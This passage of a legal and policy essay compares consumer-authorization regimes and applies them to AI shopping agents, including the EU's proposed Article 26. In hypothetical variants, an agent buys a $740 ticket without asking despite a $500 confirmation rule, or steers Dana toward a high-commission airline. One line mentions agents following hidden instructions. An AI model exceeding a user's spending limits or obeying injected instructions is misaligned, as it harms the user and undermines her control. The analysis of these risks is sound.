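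If a payment will differ from the previous one or from the amount she authorized, the company or the bank must give her written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days beforehand. She can instead choose to be notified only about payments outside an agreed range. She can stop a payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. If she tells the bank by phone, it may require written confirmation within 14 days.

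Most purchases by AI agents are too irregular to qualify for these protections. An agent that buys ink when the printer runs low might order twice in March and then not until June. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the consumer usually still bears the loss, as Dana does with the $740 ticket, but doesn't get the copy and the notice that come with a gym membership.

Nacha, which writes the rules for bank debits on the US automated clearing house network, filled a similar gap in September 2021. Its rules had covered single payments and payments at regular intervals, but not irregular payments to the same company. Nacha added the "standing authorization," which a customer can give in writing or orally. The customer then starts each payment with a further action, such as sending a text message or tapping in an app.

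That further action is a problem when an AI agent can take it. If Dana sends the text herself, she has specifically approved that payment, but if her agent sends it, a court would have to decide whether the act was hers, a question the standing authorization was supposed to make easier.

### Discretion in a brokerage account

A broker with discretion over a customer's account is a closer equivalent of an agent that chooses what to buy. Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, bars a broker from using his own judgment in an account until the customer has given written authorization to a "stated individual" and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account frequently, and it may not make trades that are excessive in size or frequency for that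 customer.

The rule has an exception for discretion over time and price. A customer can phone her broker, ask him to buy 100 shares of a particular company and let him choose when to buy. She needs no written authorization because she has chosen the security and the amount. But the broker's discretion ends that day unless she signs and dates a document extending it.

The exception would treat Dana's instruction to "buy this flight if the fare drops below $500" differently from "find me a flight under $500." The first instruction leaves little to dispute beyond the price and timing. The second lets the agent choose the flight, which is how Dana ends up with the impossible connection in variant D. FINRA also requires the firm, not the customer, to review each discretionary order. No equivalent rule requires an agent provider to review its shopping agent's purchases.

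### India's e-mandates

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, introduced rules in 2019 for recurring card payments, which it calls e-mandates. The customer registers the mandate with an additional authentication check, such as a one-time code. She sets a fixed amount or, if payments will vary, a maximum. At least 24 hours before each charge, her bank must tell her the merchant, amount and date, and she can then cancel that payment or the whole mandate. The bank must also notify her after the charge.

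Later payments don't need another check if they are within a set limit. The central bank raised that limit in steps from ₹2,000 to ₹15,000 in 2022, and to ₹100,000 in 2023 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The customer has to authenticate each payment above the limit, so larger payments need specific approval even under a standing delegation.

A day's notice suits a subscription. It suits a flight less well, because the fare may be gone by the next morning.

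| Regime | Form | Limits | Duration | Notice | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney (Uniform Act) | Signed document; notarizing it creates a presumption that the signature is genuine | Gifts, trusts and some other powers need an express grant | Until death, revocation or the end of its purpose or term | None for each act, but the agent must normally keep records | At any time, but a third party who doesn't know may still rely on it |
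| Regulation E preauthorized transfers | Signed or similarly authenticated writing, with a copy | Payments at substantially regular intervals | As agreed, or until revoked | 10 days before a payment of a different amount | Notice to the bank three business days before payment |
| Nacha standing authorization | Written or oral, plus an action by the consumer for each payment | Payments to one company on the terms she accepted | As agreed, or until revoked | No separate advance notice, since she starts each payment | As the authorization explains |
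| FINRA Rule 3260 | Written authorization to a named individual, accepted by the firm | No excessive trading | Until withdrawn; time and price discretion normally lasts one day | Firm approves each order and reviews the account | The customer withdraws authority; the rule sets no procedure |
| India's e-mandates | Registration with an additional authentication check | Customer's maximum, plus a cap on payments without a new check | Validity period, which the customer can change | 24 hours before each charge, and again afterwards | Online at any time |

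All five regimes require a deliberate act at the start. They differ more in what happens later. Several rely on someone other than the agent to notice a problem: the bank in India, the firm under FINRA's rule, and the consumer under Regulation E.

### An approval that covered more than it seemed to

In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a specific approval became a standing delegation without the customer's knowledge. Amazon's app store offered games, many of them free, that let children buy virtual items with real money. When these in-app purchases began in November 2011, a child using a parent's device generally needed no password, because Amazon had the parent's card on file. In 2012 Amazon began asking for a password for single purchases over $20.

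In early 2013, Amazon started asking for a password in more cases. But entering it for one purchase often let the child keep buying without it for 15 minutes to an hour, and Amazon did not tell the parent about this.

The Federal Trade Commission argued that charging parents in this way was an unfair practice under the FTC Act, and Judge John Coughenour in Seattle agreed. He found that Amazon had not obtained the account holder's express, informed consent to the charges. Amazon pointed to its disclosures, parental controls and refunds, but the judge thought it unreasonable to expect people to know that an app labeled free could lead to charges. In April 2017 both sides dropped their appeals, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

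The judge did not decide whether any parent had a contract with Amazon or whether a charge was unauthorized under the payment laws, and the purchasers were children, not software. Still, the reasoning applies fairly directly to a provider that takes Dana's fingerprint for one purchase and then lets her agent buy for another hour. The record would prove that Dana herself agreed to the first purchase, but not that she agreed to the later ones, unless the screen had stated that her approval would last an hour.

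Visa imagines a future in which an agent asks a user who has approved a thousand purchases whether it should stop checking with her. A "yes" would be poor evidence of what she authorized unless she could see which purchases it covered, at what prices and for how long.

### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon require agent providers to ask that question properly. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is a proposal for a regulation that would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

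Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers an "automated system," meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. As Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains, the consumer must expressly choose one of three settings when she first uses the system:

- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
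- She confirms only certain contracts, using criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She confirms none, and the agent concludes contracts on its own.

Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that, under the proposal, a user can change her choice at any time and her criteria can include a time limit on it. When the agent asks for confirmation, it must first show her key information, including the price and the merchant's identity. The provider must also confirm her choice on a durable medium, such as an email she can keep. Dolejš adds that the definition of an agent may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, and that it covers a system even if the user approves every purchase.

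The durable record would give Dana her own evidence of what she allowed, so she wouldn't have to ask the provider for it. Regulation E's copy helps a gym member in the same way. The record would show Dana's settings, but not necessarily the instruction she gave for a particular flight.

#### Agents with a conflict of interest

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose the conflict and ask the consumer before concluding the contract, whatever setting she chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, while one that earns commissions would have to ask each time. Legal 500 compares this product requirement to an agent's duty of loyalty.

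The rule addresses a risk that a spending limit can't. Dana's agent could stay under $500 and still choose the airline that pays the provider the highest commission. But if a provider earns a commission on nearly every purchase, its users will see a confirmation screen nearly every time and may stop reading the disclosures on it.

#### What the article leaves to other law

Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would cover an agent that buys a plane ticket but not one that takes out travel insurance or a loan. It also would not replace a bank's own checks, so a user who turned off all confirmation might still have to approve the amount and payee in her banking app.

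The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law. In July, CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), the think tank's summary of a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, had named this as the first thing the EU should settle. The paper itself, also titled *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), describes a more specific problem. Under article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who orders online must "explicitly acknowledge" that she has to pay, usually by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for her.

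If the trader doesn't comply with that rule, the consumer isn't bound. Most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport, but this rule does, so Dana could use it against an airline. The airline would answer that it displayed the right button and the agent pressed it. Busch points out that an agent ordering through a direct connection between computer systems has no button to press, so sellers can't comply with such rules as they stand.

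Suppose that in variant B Dana told her agent to ask her about anything over $500, and it bought the $740 ticket without asking. The provider would have breached article 26, and the proposal treats such a breach as an unfair practice in itself. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The proposal would give Dana a better claim against the provider than she has now, but it wouldn't cancel the ticket or determine whether her bank must refund the payment.

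Busch has praised the new rules, which he says are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchasing decisions (*Digitalregeln*, a set of expert statements by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he is not a detached observer. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority raised a similar concern about people delegating purchases in ways they can no longer easily scrutinize, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

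### How much an approval proves

A specific approval is better proof than a standing delegation only if the user looks at the actual terms, which lawyers tend to assume she does.

The best figures come from programming, where agents ask permission far more often than shopping agents do. Anthropic's Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these prompts, and warned that people stop paying close attention after approving so many. In February 2026 it had reported that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

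An approval rate of 93% is possible whether or not people read what they approve. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, and a careful user rejects all of those plus 5% of the good ones because she has changed her mind. She approves about 93%. So does a user who reads nothing and rejects 7% of prompts at random. The more important measure is how often people approve something they don't want, which can't be calculated from the overall rate.

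Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten purchases an agent proposes is wrong, and that Dana approves 95% of the right ones. If she approves only 10% of the wrong ones, her approval raises the probability that she wanted a purchase from 90% to about 99%. If she approves 90% of the wrong ones, the probability rises only to about 90.5%, although the log would look the same in court in both cases.

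Research on other prompts suggests that inattention is common. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings, and found in 2015 that activity in visual areas dropped sharply after people saw the same warning a second time. People become habituated in this way without deciding to be careless.

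People do heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A purchase also differs from a file permission because most people care about the total on the screen. Dana might well notice $740, but she seems less likely to notice that her connection leaves one hour for customs, particularly if the layover is in small print on her 30th approval of the month.

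A court may not care whether the user read what she approved. Contract law generally holds a person to terms she accepted without reading, as long as the screen gave her fair notice and her click clearly signaled agreement. An airline can therefore win its case with an unread approval, even if the approval reveals little about what the user wanted. Regulators are more likely to ask what the user wanted, as the FTC did with Amazon.

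A provider could directly measure how much attention a user pays to approvals. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A provider could occasionally ask a consenting user to approve a wrong purchase, tell her afterwards that it was a test, and never place the order. If she caught most of them, her other approvals would be much better evidence of authorization.

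### When a delegation is the better evidence

Suppose Dana lets her agent reorder printer ink from one shop, for up to $60 a month, for six months. She chooses the limits herself, the provider sends her a copy, and she gets a message the day before each order with a button to cancel it. Another user approves each of her agent's purchases, about 40 a month, with one tap. If both dispute an ink order, Dana's record may be more convincing because she considered the ink purchases when nothing else was competing for her attention and had several later chances to object.

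She may ignore the notices as readily as the other user ignores the prompts. Her silence is also weaker evidence than a tap, since a notice might have gone to spam. The notices therefore shouldn't be the only evidence that she authorized an order. They support a permission that was already narrow, and they let her stop an order before the money leaves.

A delegation is weakest when the user didn't foresee the problem, as in variant D. A specific approval can work better in that case, but only if the approval screen draws attention to the connection. In variant C, a request to approve a gift card would probably have stopped the purchase, because Dana was expecting a flight. A list of permitted purchases would also have stopped it, without depending on her attention.

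The provider's wording also matters. If the provider fills in a $5,000 monthly limit by default and Dana presses "continue," she has made one careless decision instead of 40, with more money at risk.

This favors something like the middle option in article 26. The user delegates routine purchases within narrow terms, and the agent asks about anything expensive, unfamiliar or hard to reverse. Fewer prompts should make each one easier to take seriously, as with the rarer browser warnings. Anthropic's data gives some evidence that people can supervise an agent without approving every action. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. However, programmers often watch the agent as it works, and few people will watch an agent make routine purchases.

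Busch adds, in favor of delegation, that an agent can read all the terms and may be less susceptible than a person to click fatigue and to sales tricks such as countdown timers. He calls this benefit plausible but unproven. Agents also have their own weaknesses, such as following hidden instructions that no human shopper would follow.

### Ending a delegation

A specific approval ends with the purchase, while a standing delegation continues until it expires or the user revokes it. To revoke it, she may have to tell several companies, because a message to one doesn't necessarily reach the others. The provider controls the agent, a wallet may hold the payment token, her bank may have her card on a list for recurring charges, and a shop may have stored the card itself.

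The older regimes differ on who bears the risk in the meantime. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, someone who deals with the agent in good faith is protected until he actually knows that the authority has ended. Regulation E lets a consumer stop a preauthorized payment through her bank, even if the company taking the money never cooperates. In the EU, a payer generally can't revoke a payment order once her bank has received it, but she can stop a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due.

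Those deadlines depend on someone knowing the payment date in advance. An AI agent may find a flight and buy it within a minute. If Dana presses "stop" at 2:13 p.m. and the agent pays at 2:14, the outcome may depend on when the provider received her message and whether the agent checked for it before paying. A provider that records only the payment will struggle to prove that her authorization was still in force.

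Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent took out a subscription in March while it had authority, Dana still has to cancel the subscription after she revokes that authority in June. Some users will never revoke anything, because they have died or can no longer manage their affairs. A software agent will keep ordering groceries for them, whereas a human assistant would probably hear what had happened.

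An expiration date solves part of the problem because it ends the permission without anyone having to send a message. Visa's rules for agent providers require one. A short period also makes the permission more believable, since an instruction from last week is better evidence of what someone wants today than one from two years ago. But the user has to renew the permission, and frequent renewals become another prompt to click through.

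### Purchases that fit neither card category

Many standing delegations also fit neither of the card networks' two payment categories. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the cardholder takes part. In a merchant-initiated payment, the merchant charges her later with her prior permission.

FBT Gibbons explain that the technical rules require a merchant-initiated payment to carry an identifier from the original transaction, in which the customer took part. This identifier, which Mastercard calls a Trace ID and Visa has an equivalent of, shows that the customer set up the arrangement. But if Dana's agent picks an airline she has never dealt with, there is no original transaction to supply the identifier.

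If the airline treats the purchase as cardholder-initiated, the bank may try to authenticate Dana. Online, banks do this through 3-D Secure, which can use up to 150 pieces of data about the device and its user to let a normal purchase through without interruption. A purchase by an agent running in a data center doesn't look normal, so the bank asks for something like a texted code. The agent has no phone or fingerprint, so the payment fails unless Dana is there to help.

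Two workarounds exist. A merchant or payment platform can start the authentication itself while the customer is away, if it can link the payment to a mandate she authenticated earlier. Some corporate cards are also exempt. Neither workaround was designed for consumers' shopping agents, and banks differ in how strictly they apply their checks.

The category also affects what evidence the merchant has in a dispute. It can produce the original agreement for a subscription, or signs that the customer was there for an ordinary online purchase. For an agent's purchase it may have neither, while the provider has the instruction that would explain the payment. Nacha dealt with a similar gap by creating a category between single and recurring debits, though it still expects the consumer to start each payment. The card networks could create a category for delegated purchases and require that the merchant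 receive a record of the delegation.

Some agents may not use cards. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software pay websites in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle almost immediately, and FBT Gibbons notes that the protocol gives the payer no right to a chargeback. If Dana's agent overspends this way, she can ask the seller for a refund or pursue the provider, but no card issuer can reverse the payment. A low spending limit on the agent would protect her better than any record of what she meant.
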